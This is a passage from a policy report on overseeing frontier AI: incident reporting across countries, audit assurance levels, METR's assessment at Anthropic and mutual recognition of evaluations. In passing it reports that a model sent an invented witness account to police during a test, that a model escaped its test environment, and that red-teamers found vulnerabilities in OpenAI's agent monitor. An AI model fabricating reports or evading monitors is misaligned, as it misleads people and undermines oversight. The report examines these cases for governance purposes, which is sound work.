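A single global hub for incident reports would be simplest for companies, but it would need detailed accounts of weaknesses in American and Chinese models, which neither government is likely to hand over. It would also be an obvious target for spies. Linked national systems are more realistic. Each country would keep its own full reports and share a short record under a common reference number, so that nobody counted the same event once for each country it affected.

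Current law does little to connect countries' incident reporting systems. Under SB 53, California can pass reports to its legislature, its governor, state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, predicts that many governments will want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so other laws may repeat its omissions.

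Under SB 53, California may let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least equivalent. Governments could recognise each other's rules in the same way. A developer with an incident in six countries would then file a full report in one and send the other five a copy of the shared record.

Many countries don't yet have an incident reporting system to link with others. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. At most seven of them (fewer than 30%) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The OECD's monitor could receive reports for countries without their own system, if staff were assigned to read and respond to them.

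### Whistleblowers

Some incidents will become known only if an employee reports them. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI points out that outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation for making reports or taking part in government investigations. An evaluator who depends on a developer for access and future contracts may therefore have good reason to keep quiet.

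The EU chapter treats an absence of retaliation as one sign of a healthy risk culture, along with anonymous staff surveys and yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy. These are examples, not firm requirements, though EU whistleblower law applies separately. The chapter's lead drafters also wanted the AI Office to have a dedicated channel that allowed anonymous communication, and the Office opened one in November 2025.

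In the Paris Declaration, governments committed to offering secure channels for "employees and other relevant stakeholders", which could include evaluators and contractors. Whistleblowers would need reasonable grounds for their concerns but would not have to prove that harm had occurred. An engineer in Canada who reports an American developer to a French authority would need protection in all three countries, but the Declaration does not explain how the signatories would provide it.

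### Rapid alerts

Unlike a report, which explains what happened, an alert tells people what to do before anyone fully understands the problem. Even the EU's two-day deadline is too long if a thief has just copied the weights of a model with advanced hacking skills. The first alert should go out within hours and needs to include only the model's name, what has happened, whether it is continuing and what recipients should do.

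The Paris signatories call rapid alert systems essential and want to build on existing cybersecurity arrangements. In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, they only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents and of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents, failures of control and precursor signals. The text does not set a severity scale or a contact point. The signatories could start with the OECD's scale, which runs from hazard through serious hazard, incident and serious incident to disaster.

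China did not sign in Paris, so an alert about a Chinese model would need another route, such as the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September. Both the Paris network and the US-China channel need regular drills and duty officers who answer at night.

### Liability, security and trivial reports

Companies worry that their reports will be used against them in court, and their lawyers may advise them to write as little as possible. Under the EU chapter, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the code is voluntary, so a claimant may still be able to use the report. Legislators could prevent courts from treating a report as proof of fault while still letting victims obtain the underlying logs. Full immunity would go too far, because a company could then escape responsibility for serious negligence by reporting it.

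Reports can also help attackers, since an account of how a model got out of its test environment might show someone how to make it happen again. This is a good reason to separate the shared record from the technical file, but incidents should still be reported. In its October report, Anthropic withheld the organisations' names to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems but still described what the models had done.

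Trivial reports could overwhelm regulators. The Code lets developers combine similar incidents from the same reporting period, and a common system could accept minor near misses as quarterly totals. Developers can also do much of the sorting. In Anthropic's large search, an automated filter cut 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. An earlier AI-assisted search had missed an incident, so people should check a sample of what the software discards. Under the present thresholds, too few reports seem a greater danger than too many.

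### What a common report form could contain now

Most of the necessary fields already exist in the EU and OECD forms. The table fills them in for the Philadelphia case.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Shared reference number | The same number in every country |
| Who is reporting | Anthropic, the developer |
| Dates of the event, its discovery and notice to those affected | 18 July, 28 September and 7 October 2026 |
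| Country or countries affected | United States |
| Model, version and setting | Claude Haiku 4.5, in an automated test on live websites |
| What happened | The model sent an invented witness account to the police |
| Type and severity of harm | No known harm; hazard |
| What prevented worse harm | The tip ended up in spam |
| Known or suspected causes | The instructions did not rule out submitting forms |
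| Number of runs searched and similar events found | From Anthropic's logs |
| Action taken | Live internet access suspended for internal evaluations; changes to training |
| Who may see the report | A public summary, with full logs for the regulator |

Adding the discovery date to incident reports would be a small change that made them much more useful. The EU chapter, SB 53 and the OECD framework all have a place for when an incident happened, but none has a separate field for when the developer found out. Regulators comparing reports could miss, for example, that one company takes two days to notice its models' mistakes while another takes ten weeks.

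The reporter should be able to send the first seven fields immediately, marking anything still unknown, and complete the others as the investigation continues. A member of the public may know only what happened, where and when. The authority should accept that report and ask the developer for the rest.

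## Checking that companies follow the practices

Incident reports reveal some of a company's failures, but they don't show whether it keeps its promises when nothing goes wrong. To find that out, an outsider has to check whether the company has published a safety policy, whether staff follow it, and whether the policy lowers the risk.

Suppose the developer of the coding model publicly promises to run a simulated break-in before every release. Only someone with access to the company's records can tell whether staff ran the test on the version that customers received. Even a test on the right version achieves little if the filter staff add afterwards is easy to get around.

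### What each kind of check can show

| Check | Did the company publish a policy? | Did it follow the policy? | Did the policy lower the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading published reports | Yes | Only on the company's word | No |
| Reviewing internal documents | Yes | Partly, if the documents are accurate | Shows whether the company's argument is sound |
| Testing the models | No | Shows whether the company's test results hold up | Shows whether safeguards stop the testers' attacks |
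| Full audit | Yes | Yes, in the areas the auditors sample | Gives the best evidence, but not proof |

A document review can expose a weak argument without anyone testing a model. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey on how people used the model, which METR thought provided little information about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and imprecise questions.

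But reviewers who see only documents depend on what the company wrote down. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions, but a veto still does harm because readers cannot know whether other reviews went unpublished.

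Evaluators with access to models can gather their own evidence. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. This included access to the models' raw chains of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers.

An auditor can confirm that a company did everything it promised, but no check can fully settle whether those measures lowered the risk, or lowered it enough. For loss of control, Cotra thinks it is hard to say with confidence how high the risk could be even a few months ahead.

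### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much confidence they justify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much to rely on an audit's result. The costs below are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Who audits | A claim it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | One organisation or a small team | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
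| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Systems with all safeguards removed; sample logs; records of computing use and decisions; staff interviews | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors | The company's test results are repeatable, and it followed its release rule for this model |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; authority to examine any process | Several accredited auditors whom the company does not pay | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
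| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several independent teams, probably with governments | The company is keeping to an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, so they learn about the model but little about the company. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which auditors can tell whether a company followed its policy. They can catch sloppy work and selective reporting, and can confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, auditors should uncover most concealment. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

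They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought AAL-3 could be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

Auditors can also reach the wrong conclusion about a company even when their findings about what they examined are correct. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen. The auditors may examine a well-guarded public product while staff use an internal version with wider permissions. The company may loosen a filter a week after the audit. Two components may each be safe alone but dangerous together. The public service may be secure while the computers that store the weights are not. The researchers therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, and findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption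 no longer holds.

Several of the paper's contributors work at organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. But they say plainly what each level would miss, so the scale is useful even to someone who doubts that the higher levels are needed.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published what may be the deepest outside assessment of a frontier developer so far, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had promised METR "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

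Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

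METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but weak evidence for any particular number. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

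The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate safety concern, but a company protecting a commercial lead would say the same, and an outsider cannot tell which motive mattered more.

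METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Without that right, readers might have assumed the published evidence was complete.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at AAL-2 to have access to records of computing use. METR's work matched that level in duration and interviews, but it covered one question about one company and lacked some of the evidence expected at that level.

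The access did let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it believed internally. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in its private report. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but it understated the acceleration by leaving out how close the estimate was to two.

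That limit matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as the threshold for AI-accelerated research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the speed-up is measured against the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI must be a plausible cause of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

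Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, went further and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. That same week, Anthropic had told investors only that it might "imminently" cross it. Days later, it said it had. METR's findings may have influenced the change, though the timing alone does not prove it. The dispute was hard to settle because the limit was exactly two, while a careful estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3. A policy with such a limit should state in advance who makes the estimate and which point in the range counts.

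METR's assessment helped to show whether Anthropic was following its policy, but not whether the policy made anyone safer. An exercise at OpenAI came closer to testing whether a company's practices improve safety. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI monitored its agents would have missed them. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

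### Who can demand access

METR saw only what Anthropic agreed to show it. Governments differ greatly in what they can obtain from an unwilling company.

| | European Union | California | United Kingdom | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | AI Act | SB 53 | None specific to frontier AI | Voluntary agreements |
| Can it demand information? | Yes | Only the documents and reports the law lists | No | No |
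| Can it test a model without consent? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | None | None |

The EU has the strongest powers, and they are new. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

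California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Since January 2026, it has required developers to publish a safety framework and follow it if they have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models above the state's compute threshold. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The law also requires the incident reports and whistleblower protections already described and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

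The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* explains that because companies have most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. This produces information that legislators can use later, without setting rules now that may turn out to be wrong. Verification is the weak part, because SB 53 does not require an outside audit or give California a right to test a model. The Carnegie researchers say the state needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem.

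The law may also discourage precise promises. California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, so promising 150 hours of expert testing is legally riskier than promising "appropriate" testing. The state could reduce this problem by setting a minimum level of detail for frameworks, one of the choices the Carnegie researchers say it has to make early.

Britain's AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, but as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it cannot compel a company to share a model. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of powers over model access and of independent verification among the gaps in Britain's framework. It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action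 when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The government has not committed itself. In September Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told the committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration.

Giving AISI a reserve legal power to demand information from companies need not end their voluntary cooperation, which is least reliable when they expect bad news. The argument against such a power is that engineers who cooperate freely may explain what a strange result means, whereas a company under a legal order may respond through lawyers and hand over as few files as it can.

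The US federal government also needs companies' consent for CAISI's tests and for the 30 days of early access in the June 2026 executive order. A company may not feel entirely free to refuse, since the government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 that summer. Access before release lets the government learn what a model can do, but not whether the developer followed its own policy.

In late September, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves". The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

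On 6 December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The companies have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, so the auditors may start work before the standards are agreed. If the companies write those standards alone, an audit could show only that they met standards they chose themselves.

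### What evaluators should disclose and withhold

Canada's institute proposed disclosure rules for AI evaluators in the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* Under these rules, evaluators would be as open as possible by default. At a minimum, they would state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflict of interest.

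They should hold back datasets with dangerous content, attack methods that would help someone misuse a model, and enough of the test questions to stop developers from training on them. They can still explain how they built and checked a secret dataset, and perhaps include a few artificial examples.

How much to share also depends on the audience. If evaluators found a way around the coding model's safeguards, the public could learn that an attack existed and how often it worked. A government institute could see the method under suitable controls. The developer would need every detail to fix the fault.

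The Canadian proposal covers what evaluators choose to withhold, but not redactions that a company imposes on them. METR's terms are a good model for those cases. A company should not be able to veto a whole report, and evaluators should always be free to say that a company removed something, what kind of evidence it was, and whether their conclusion depends on it. Commercial secrecy is not among the Canadian institute's three reasons for withholding, so material that a company removes for commercial secrecy should still go to a regulator that can protect it.

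### Accepting another country's evaluation

Few countries can repeat every evaluation, so most will have to rely on someone else's. Countries already do this for chemicals. Under an OECD system dating from 1981, participating countries accept each other's safety tests if the laboratories follow agreed methods and governments inspect them. Each country still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical. Sharing test results while leaving decisions to each country would also suit frontier AI, because governments disagree much more about acceptable risk than about how to count successful break-ins.

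Before Canada could rely on a Singaporean evaluation of the coding model, it would need to know that the evaluators were competent, independent and able to keep secrets. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with separate endorsements for specialities, overseen by an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. They take the idea from the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Each country's accreditation body could inspect the others' work, so that Canada would not have to examine every Singaporean evaluator itself.

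The report would then need a common format. Besides the items on the Canadian institute's list, it should give the assurance level, the state of the safeguards during testing, any redactions, and the changes to the model that would invalidate the result. CAISI already has a template for evaluation reports. The AAIMES Network warns that too rigid a format could encourage gaming, so evaluators should have space to report anything the form does not cover.

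Canadian officials would sometimes need to see more than the report. Two or three of them could read the sensitive evidence in Singapore under a strict confidentiality agreement, rather than receive a copy. Software may eventually make the trip unnecessary. Anthropic and AISI have taken part in tests of OpenMined's PySyft framework that used secure enclaves, which are sealed-off parts of a chip that protect data while a computer works on it.

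Finally, Canada would repeat a random sample of the tests. Rerunning 20 of them would turn up at least one error 88% of the time if one in ten of the original results were wrong, but only 18% of the time if one in a hundred were. So spot checks can catch careless evaluators but will usually miss a single falsified result. This kind of recognition would suit countries that expect honest mistakes from each other more than deceit. The United States and China would need something closer to AAL-4, which nobody can yet provide.

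Developers might also look for the most lenient country and ask other countries to accept its results. Canada could prevent some of this by choosing the evaluator from the accredited list, and by suspending recognition when its spot checks repeatedly produced different results from the original evaluations.

### Conflicts of interest, secrecy and a small pool of evaluators

Evaluators can lose their independence without taking any money. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is a harder problem because METR's work depends on that access. Anthropic sensibly says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but it still chooses its own evaluators.

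Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the company to pay the auditor. Governments could fund evaluations by charging every large developer a fee, and have an accreditation body assign the evaluators. Developers then couldn't reward a friendly evaluator with more work or drop a critical one. Recognition agreements should require at least that an accreditation body assign the evaluators, because a country that accepts a foreign report could be relying on findings that the developer influenced.

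When several governments share an evaluator, it may also hold sensitive information about rival companies, which makes it an attractive target. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. In May, they tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Accreditation should therefore include a security test, with stricter requirements for evaluators that handle model weights or unredacted reports.

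The shortage of evaluators is both the best reason for mutual recognition and its main weakness. METR's assessment took about 28 person-weeks for one question at one company. If twelve companies each had a similar assessment every year for each of the four risks in the EU Code, the work would occupy about 29 people full time. If ten countries each required their own assessments, it would take about 290 people, all with skills that AI companies also want to hire. The EU Code already lets signatories go ahead without an outside evaluator if they search early and cannot find a qualified one.

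If ten countries accept the same evaluation, any mistakes in it will affect all of them. A regulator that asked for a second opinion might get one from people who had advised on the first. METR, for example, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, while also partnering with AISI and giving technical help to the EU's AI Office. Countries should use some of the effort they save by recognising one another's evaluations to train new teams, and let them practise by repeating evaluations whose results are already known.
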